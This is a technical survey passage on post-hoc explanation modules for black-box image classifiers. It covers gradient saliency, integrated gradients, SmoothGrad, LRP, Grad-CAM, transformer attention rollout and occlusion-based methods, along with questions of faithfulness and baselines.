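# Post-hoc explanation modules for black-box image classifiers

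## What a post-hoc explanation module is

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a label without showing what the label depended on. A post-hoc explanation module is a procedure or extra neural network attached to the classifier after training to find that out. The classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed ("frozen"), so the module doesn't change its predictions. Most modules produce a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the photograph. The map shows attributions, which are numbers for how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output. Other modules produce pictures of what the classifier treats as typical of a class.

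*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of AI for tissue slides. It treats explanations as artifacts that need their own evaluation, and does not assume that they reveal the classifier's internal reasoning. The heatmap is an output of the module, and it takes evidence to establish whether it also describes the classifier.

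### From pixels to a label

Suppose ResNet-50 is given a photograph of a goldfinch. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang et al., 2015) presented this 50-layer network, which was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, including goldfinch.

The input photograph is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the previous grid to produce a new one, called a feature map. From the first layer to the last, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 positions to 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. A channel is one two-dimensional sheet of the feature map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a map of where some visual pattern is present. The patterns come from training rather than from anyone's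 choice.

Average pooling then discards the positions. For each channel $k$ it averages the 49 values into one number, $F_k$. A linear layer multiplies these averages by learned weights, a separate set for each class, and adds them up (there may also be a constant, which matters little here):

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

$S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its raw score. A last step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one:

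$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The probability of "goldfinch" rises when its logit rises or when the logits of other classes fall. A patch of the photograph that lowers the "robin" logit without changing the "goldfinch" logit therefore belongs on a map of the goldfinch probability, but not on a map of the goldfinch logit. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

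### What a module has access to

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. ResNet-50 is a black box only because of its complexity. Anyone can download and read its weights, but classifying a single photograph takes 3.8 billion multiplications and additions. A commercial diagnostic tool whose vendor withholds the weights is usually a black box for both reasons.

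A module that can access only the classifier's outputs has to alter the photograph and record how the score changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for working this way even when more access is available. The same module then works with any classifier, so an engineer can compare two classifiers, or replace one, without learning a new kind of explanation. It also works on vendors' closed products, as Innani and colleagues point out, though some versions need thousands of runs of the classifier for one tissue slide. An output-only module cannot show which channels carried the effect.

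Other modules use activations and gradients from inside the classifier. Activations are the values in the feature maps for this photograph, and gradients are the rates at which a logit changes as a pixel or an activation changes. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all 150,528 inputs. However, these modules need the classifier's weights, and often a particular architecture as well.

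Some modules need training data. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) distinguishes feature-level methods, which mark parts of the input, from sample-level methods, which look for the training examples that contributed to an output. Explainer networks, which are themselves neural networks, also need images to learn from.

### The alternative: building the explanation in

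An alternative to explaining a finished classifier is to design one that is easier to interpret. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compares these approaches by predictive accuracy, which is how well the classifier fits the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the classifier has learned. Post-hoc analysis does not change predictive accuracy. Constraining the classifier's design may reduce it in return for better descriptive accuracy.

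ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, is an example of such a design. It classifies birds into 200 species. Up to the 7 × 7 feature map it is an ordinary convolutional network. Instead of averaging over the 49 positions, as ResNet-50 does, it compares each position with a set of prototypes, ten per species. During training, each prototype takes on the value of the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so it corresponds to, say, the head of a particular woodpecker. The network converts the distance between patch and prototype into a similarity score, keeps the highest score for each prototype, and adds up the weighted scores to get the logits. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity scores were 6.499 for a prototypical head and 4.392 for a prototypical wing. The network used these scores to compute the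 logit, so they didn't have to be reconstructed afterwards. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes, and it was higher for two of the six networks.

Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for classifiers like ProtoPNet and that using post-hoc explanation for them is a mistake. She argues in part that an explanation that matched the classifier completely would be the classifier, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. That seems right for modules that try to imitate the whole classifier. The argument is weaker against a map of which regions mattered in one photograph, which can be correct even though it leaves out most of the computation.

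Building an explanation into a model doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate, either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay about language systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are exact, but the crop shown to the reader is approximate because it comes from enlarging a 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph. The reader also has to guess which feature of the crop matters. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed the design to show several patches per prototype, which makes it easier to see what the patches share, such as a shade of blue.

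### Three questions about one goldfinch

People reading an explanation can easily confuse three questions: which parts of this photograph moved this score, what the classifier treats as typical of goldfinches, and what a person would call typical of goldfinches.

A post-hoc explanation module tries to show what moved one score for one photograph. The answer can be surprising, as in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, where the map for a correctly classified goldfinch marks the green background. The answer also depends on whether the question is about one class or the choice between two. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and that "Why Husky?" is a different question from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". For example, yellow feathers might raise the logits for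 goldfinch and another yellow bird equally. They would then help explain the goldfinch logit but not why the classifier chose one bird over the other.

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is in the image. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Maps for different classes do not look alike with every method or photograph. On a picture of a domed building, the maps of Zhou and colleagues marked the round upper part for "dome" and the flat lower part for "palace".

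An explanation can show what the classifier treats as typical of a class, without reference to any particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and, with the weights frozen, adjusted the pixels until the logit of the chosen class was high. They wrote that the result depicts "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined single channels by collecting the nine photographs that activated each one most. The photographs for one channel seemed to have little in common, but a reconstruction of the pattern that activated it showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

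Knowing which pattern a channel responds to is not enough to tell what influenced a given score. In one test photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The features that people consider typical of a bird can be identified without inspecting a classifier. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clay-coloured sparrow, which a birdwatcher might recognise by its head and wing bars. Readers easily assume that a classifier relies on the same features. A heatmap over the head of a goldfinch shows at most that pixels in that area moved the logit, perhaps through a colour or an edge that no birdwatcher would mention. It does not show that the classifier recognises goldfinches by their heads, as a birdwatcher does.

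### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful saliency map more exactly, as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

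People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, and prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

The clearest cases of one property without the other occur when a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the class. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built such cases by placing small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adding a coloured square in the upper-left corner that corresponded to the type of clothing in up to 95% of the images. A small ResNet trained on these images came to depend on the square. As the link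 between square and label got stronger, the network did better on test images with the same link and worse on images with randomly assigned squares.

For a classifier like this, a faithful map marks the corner. The map looks wrong to anyone who expects a coat classifier to use the coat, but it correctly shows a fault in the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues note that such maps can score very well on faithfulness because they mark the square.

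A plausible attribution map can be misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed the attributions onto the clothing. The share of attribution on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything except the clothing masked raised it by up to 4.8 points. When they combined all their training terms on the images with the strongest corner shortcut, the classifier relied more on the clothing, but the faithfulness scores of its maps fell. They interpret this as a sign that the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the classifier had. Post-hoc modules never retrain the classifier, so these results don't measure how often ordinary maps mislead, but they do show that a map's appearance can improve much more than the classifier's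 behaviour.

### What stands in for a missing part

To test whether the goldfinch's wing mattered, we can remove it and see how the logit changes. ResNet-50 needs a number for each of its 150,528 inputs, so removing the wing means replacing its pixels with other values, called the baseline. Many explanation methods face this problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) groups 26 methods that simulate the removal of features, and they differ partly in how they remove them.

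Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball".

But objects can also be grey or black. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a black pixel may be a placeholder for missing content or part of the picture. Integrated gradients measures each pixel against a baseline, and the Distill article shows that if the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution because they do not differ from it. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with parts of that colour. Using a blurred copy of the image avoids this problem but favours fine detail, since smooth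 areas change little when blurred. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so one averages over many draws. Using the mean of the training images does not avoid the single-colour problem either. For ImageNet, that mean is a uniform grey image, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

A classifier may also favor some classes when it is given only a baseline. If a black image carried no information for a classifier with 1,000 classes, each class should get a probability of 0.001. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) reports that this does not happen with VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that for most of the baselines they checked, the classifier confidently predicted classes from images that contained only the baseline. They also found a trade-off among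 commonly used baselines. Those that removed information well produced out-of-distribution images, unlike anything in the classifier's training, while those that kept the image natural left information in.

When the goldfinch logit falls after a black patch covers the wing, either the classifier has lost the evidence in the wing or the photograph has become so odd that the classifier's output means little. This kind of attribution always compares the wing with a baseline, here the black patch, and is hard to interpret without knowing what the baseline is. A plain gradient map needs no baseline because it concerns tiny changes to the existing pixels. However, it measures the classifier's sensitivity to the wing, which may differ from what the wing contributed.

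### Origins

These ideas entered the study of image classifiers within about a year. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus published the grey-square experiment together with the deconvolutional network, a probe attached to a trained classifier that runs its operations roughly in reverse, from one activation back down to the pixels. Using it, they found flaws in the first two layers of the leading network of the day. To fix them, they made the filters smaller and more closely spaced, and the new version classified better. In December Simonyan and colleagues published saliency maps computed from the gradient of a logit. They showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation, differing in how it handles the step that sets negative values to zero. A year later *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that deconvolution did not always work well in networks without max-pooling, a step that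 keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and proposed a variant, guided backpropagation, in its place.

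## Maps computed from the classifier's gradients and activations

The gradient maps of 2013 require very little computation, and most of the methods in this section began as attempts to correct flaws in them. The methods differ in what the number at each pixel or region measures.

### Gradients at the photograph

If a classifier simply added up its pixels, each with its own weight, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A deep classifier is far more complicated, but very close to one photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

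$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues computed $w$, the gradient of the class logit with respect to the image, in one backward pass. For each pixel, they kept the largest of the gradient's magnitudes across the three colour channels. In the map for a goldfinch photograph, the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change in colour would change the goldfinch logit most.

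Keeping only the gradient's magnitude hides whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the logit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this made maps of ImageNet photographs clearer. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it harder to see, while brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier to see. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is worth keeping. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Maps of the same classifier can therefore look different depending on choices like these.

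Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a plain weighted sum, the product of pixel $i$'s value and its gradient is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that in a deep classifier, this product is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if the pixel's value dropped to zero. The product therefore estimates the pixel's contribution to the logit rather than the logit's sensitivity to the pixel, which the plain gradient measures.

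Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values makes the maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge on the map even if the gradients have none. They also note that a pixel with value zero always gets zero attribution. If zero means black, black objects disappear from the map, as they do with integrated gradients when the baseline is black.

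### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered to the output, a problem called gradient saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. Something similar could happen with a goldfinch photograph that contains more yellow than the classifier needs. A little less yellow would not change the output, so the yellow would get no attribution.

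Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the photograph $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the module fades the photograph in from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the input and the baseline gives an attribution of 1, the full rise in output.

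The method divides the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score, $F(x) - F(x')$, among the pixels. The attributions add up to this difference, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise users to check it.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a different path from the baseline to the photograph may divide the same total differently among the inputs. Consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs starting at 0 and ending at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the entire credit of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, changes the inputs from their starting values to their final values one at a time and averages over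 the possible orders, which gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

They argued for the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that four new sets of conditions each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. These results show that the method divides credit consistently, but not that a pixel's share predicts what happens when that pixel changes. This gap is central to the impossibility theorem discussed under proofs.

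The baseline also affects how to read the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The insides of lesions got negative attributions and their edges positive ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. That may be right, but the baseline was a black image, so the negative values are relative to black, not to healthy tissue. They acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also contain no objects, but add that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges would make the maps more plausible but have no obvious bearing on their faithfulness.

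### Averaging over noise

Plain gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues thought the speckles probably arise because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image in ways that mean little, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the decision. To check, they gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked changed a great deal.

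SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map. The module makes $n$ noisy copies of the photograph, computes $M_c$ for each and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, and preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. The averaged map shows which pixels the logit is sensitive to across the noisy copies.

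*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of an image estimates the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose logit is the original classifier's logit averaged over such copies. The map therefore correctly describes the smoothed classifier rather than the original. Some versions of the module average the gradients' magnitudes instead, and the resulting map is not the gradient of any smoothed classifier. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid colours. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a source of new noise in the maps, puts its proportion as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

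Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on 200 random images because they had no ground truth. They looked for maps that highlighted the object and left the background dark. By that standard, SmoothGrad consistently beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This is good evidence that its maps are more plausible, but if a classifier relied on the background, its map should highlight the background instead of the object.

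### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Guided backpropagation gets its clean pictures by altering what happens at each ReLU on the way back. Let $X_n$ be the value that entered the ReLU during the forward pass and $R_{n+1}$ the signal returning to it. The rule is

$$R_n = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf 1[X_n > 0]\cdot \mathbf 1[R_{n+1} > 0]$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ordinary gradient uses only the first condition and deconvolution only the second. Guided backpropagation requires both, so it drops every negative signal as well as every signal to an inactive unit. In *Striving for Simplicity* it gave cleaner pictures than deconvolution.

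Guided backpropagation no longer produces the gradient of the logit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that it cannot identify parts of the image that counted against the class. Its maps also depend little on which class is being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "tiger cat" and "boxer" maps are nearly identical. At best, the maps show fine patterns that activate the network in general, but even that is doubtful because they change little when experimenters replace the classifier's weights with random ones.

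Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass more thoroughly. It starts with the logit, calls it relevance, and divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from its two inputs. The inputs then get relevances of 4 and 2. The module repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, so the total relevance at every layer equals the logit. The resulting map shows how the logit divides among the pixels if each unit passes its relevance back this way.

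The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 2 and −1.9, the same relevance of 6 would split into 120 and −114. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add), using the ε-rule in every layer gives the same map as gradient times input, apart from the effect of the small constant. A related method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image, so it can assign credit where the gradient is zero.

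Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input, and both are 1 at $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$. The proportional rule assigns the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$, but 2 and −1 in $g$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. This example shows that LRP is not always independent of implementation, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as independent under its standard rules.

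Whether it should hold depends on what one wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the dependence a defect because training can arrive at either network by chance. Someone who wants to know how this particular network reached its output might reasonably expect the answer to depend on its wiring. But that justifies the dependence only if the rules reflect the wiring correctly, and the formula above attributes nothing to the −1 in $f$.

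### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients pass through every layer of the classifier. Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last feature map, where the remaining computation can be very simple. In ResNet-50 the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages, so one can swap the order of the two sums:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k}_{\text{map at } (i,j)}$$

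$A^k$ is channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, 49 for ResNet-50. The map shows how much each position in the last feature map added to or subtracted from the logit. For this kind of classifier, the decomposition is exact, apart from any constant in the final layer.

Many classifiers of the time had more layers between the last feature map and the logits. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and trained the networks further, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1–2 percentage points. The resulting map explains the altered classifier, which may rely on different things from the original.

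Grad-CAM avoids the alteration by taking the channel weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The module runs the photograph through the classifier, backpropagates the gradient of the chosen logit to the last feature map, and averages it over positions to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The result shows roughly what a CAM map shows, without the negative part.

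A feature map with two channels of four positions each is small enough to work through by hand:

$$A^1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The channel averages are 0.75 and 1. With class weights of 2 and −1, the logit is $2\times0.75-1\times1=0.5$. Raising any one value in channel 1 by 1 raises the channel's average by a quarter, and so raises the logit by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at all four positions, and so is its average, the channel weight. The same reasoning gives channel 2 a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is

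$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.75\\-0.25&1\end{bmatrix}$$

These four numbers add up to 0.5, the logit. CAM's weights of 2 and −1 would make every entry four times as large, but the heatmap would look the same after rescaling.

Grad-CAM's last step then replaces −0.75 and −0.25 with zero. The remaining values add up to 1.5, three times the logit. A reader sees two regions that support the class but cannot tell that the other two cancelled two thirds of that support.

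Selvaraju and colleagues justified this step by arguing that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the photograph. When they left it out, the error rate for locating labelled objects with the maps rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a strong reason to keep the step if the aim is to find objects, but the step also hides the negative regions, which help explain why the logit was only 0.5. They also proposed a companion map that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would show 0.75 and 0.25 in the two regions that the ordinary map leaves blank.

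Averaging the gradients loses no information in this example because they are the same at every position. With more layers above the feature map, the gradients can differ between positions. Suppose a channel has only two positions, one with activation 3 and gradient 1, the other with activation 1 and gradient −1. The average gradient is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies activation and gradient at each position without averaging first, and gets 3 and −1.

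### What enlarging the map hides

A Grad-CAM map computed from ResNet-50's last feature map has 49 values, each covering a 32 × 32 pixel block of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which creates smooth transitions between neighbouring values. A soft outline that seems to follow a goldfinch's head, for example, comes from this interpolation rather than from the classifier.

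The blocks are also less precise than they look, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions. By the last layer, an activation may depend on pixels well outside the block that the heatmap assigns to it.

Coarse maps can miss fine structures. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which a 14 × 14 map failed to highlight some bicycles, and they suspect that the frames were too thin for the grid. Zhou and colleagues found that their maps located objects better at higher resolution. When they removed layers from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, to get a 14 × 14 grid instead of 7 × 7, the top-5 localization error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, but the top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

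Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows a cat's stripes and not just the region the cat occupies. But the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which produced nearly the same map for the dog class. Grad-CAM supplies the class information, but only at a coarse resolution. The combined map therefore doesn't establish that the stripes, rather than something else in the same region, raised the "tiger cat" logit.

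### Changing the channel weights

Many successors to Grad-CAM keep the weighted sum of channels but compute the weights differently, aiming to improve them. Score-CAM, for example, masks the photograph with each channel and uses the class score of the masked photograph as that channel's weight. This avoids gradients but requires one run of the classifier per channel.

Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), made a larger change by leaving out the class score. Their weights depend on how the photograph differs from a group of reference images:

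$$w^* = (S_v + \lambda I)^{-1}(z - \hat\mu)$$

Here $z$ is the list of channel averages for the photograph, $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the same averages over the reference group, and $S_v$ measures how much the group varies. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Roughly, a channel gets a large weight if, in that channel, the photograph is far from the group and the group's members are close together.

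The motivating example is a student who fails a language test despite writing as well as the average student who passed. The classifier relies more on writing than on reading overall, so its gradient is larger for writing. Comparing the student with those who passed shows that the student's weakness is reading.

The reference group determines what the map explains. Using all other classes as the reference explains why the classifier chose this class, while using a single other class explains why it didn't choose that one. The reference can also be the image's own class. When ordinary zeros were the reference for handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, the maps marked broken loops and stray strokes, which Li and colleagues suspect caused the errors.

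The maps alone can't confirm that suspicion, because the formula contains neither the logit nor the weights of the classifier's final layer. Even if the goldfinch logit didn't depend on a channel at all, DiffCAM could highlight that channel for being unusual. Because the method doesn't need logits, it also works for networks trained without labels, which have features but no class logits.

### Transformers

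Vision transformers changed which internal quantities could be displayed. They cut the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each into a list of numbers called a token. Many also have a class token, from which the final layer computes the logits. In every layer, attention weights determine how much each token takes from every other token. The weights for each receiving token are positive and add up to one, so they look like a ready-made saliency map.

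A module shows raw attention by reading the class token's attention weights in the last layer, averaging them over the layer's parallel sets of weights (its "heads"), and laying the averages over the grid of image patches. The map shows which positions the class token drew from in that layer. Earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens, so in a photo of a goldfinch, the token at the wing's position may carry information from the branch or the sky.

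Attention rollout follows the mixing through all $L$ layers by multiplying their attention matrices:

$$\tilde A = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy of itself that each token carries past the attention step. Suppose the class token's attention weight on patch P is 0.5 in the second layer, and P's weight on patch Q is 0.4 in the first. Rollout halves both weights, so the route from Q through P contributes $0.25\times0.2=0.05$ to Q's total. It adds the contributions of all such routes to estimate how much of each original patch reached the class token.

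Raw attention and rollout each produce one map per photograph, regardless of the class being explained. The logits for goldfinch and robin both come from the same final class token and differ only in the weights that the last layer applies to it, which neither method uses. Attention weights also measure how much information a token takes from other tokens, but not whether that information raises or lowers a logit. A patch that lowered the goldfinch logit can therefore be as bright as one that raised it.

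Even when only one class is of interest, attention weights may not explain the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work showing that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, although other researchers still defend attention as one plausible explanation among several. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that attention is only one of the routes by which an input can affect the output of a recurrent language network. In a transformer, information also passes through the copied tokens and through the feed-forward layers that process each token separately. Rollout accounts only crudely for the copies and ignores the feed-forward layers.

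Gradient-weighted rollout brings the class back in. In a common form, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_h^{(\ell)}}\odot A_h^{(\ell)}\Big)^{+}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The module then multiplies these matrices across layers, as in ordinary rollout. If an attention weight of 0.3 has a gradient of 2 for the goldfinch logit and −1 for the robin logit, it enters the goldfinch map as 0.6 and the robin map as 0. The map shows which patches passed on information that raised the chosen logit. As in Grad-CAM, the map omits evidence against the class, and an important route can still look unimportant if the logit is saturated.

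Researchers have also extended LRP to transformers. This version propagates the class score back through both the attention and feed-forward layers, keeping the total constant at each layer. It therefore includes paths that rollout omits, but the share of the score each part of the input receives still depends on the chosen propagation rules.

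## Maps computed by hiding parts of the image

Most of the methods in this section use only the classifier's outputs. They differ in which parts of the image they hide, which parts they hide together, and how they turn the resulting scores into a map.

A made-up classifier illustrates the differences. It gives a photograph a "bird" score of 0.9 if the beak or the wing is visible and 0.1 if neither is. The sky and everything else in the photograph have no effect.

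### One region at a time

Sliding-window occlusion turns the grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus into a map:

1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and record the score.
2. Cover one square with the baseline and run the classifier again.
3. Record the fall in the score as the attribution of that square.
4. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole photograph. Where positions overlap, average the results.

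The classifier must run once for each position of the square that hides part of the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64 × 64 pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. That gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs, plus one for the original photograph.

If the square covers only the bird's beak, the wing is still visible and the score stays at 0.9. The same happens if it covers only the wing. Both parts get an attribution of zero, like the sky, so the map is blank. This correctly shows that the classifier would still recognise the bird if a leaf covered its beak. But the classifier does use both parts, since covering them together would lower the score by 0.8. A square large enough to cover both would reveal this, but the map would also mark whatever lies between them.

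A region's attribution can also be negative, meaning that hiding the region raises the class probability. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) obscured a box around the back bumper of a truck, and the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Random combinations of regions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides several regions at once:

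1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Choose a random set of superpixels to keep, grey out the others and run the classifier.
3. Repeat this $N$ times.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are visible. Use only the $K$ most useful superpixels, and show their weights as the attributions.

The fit minimises

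$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

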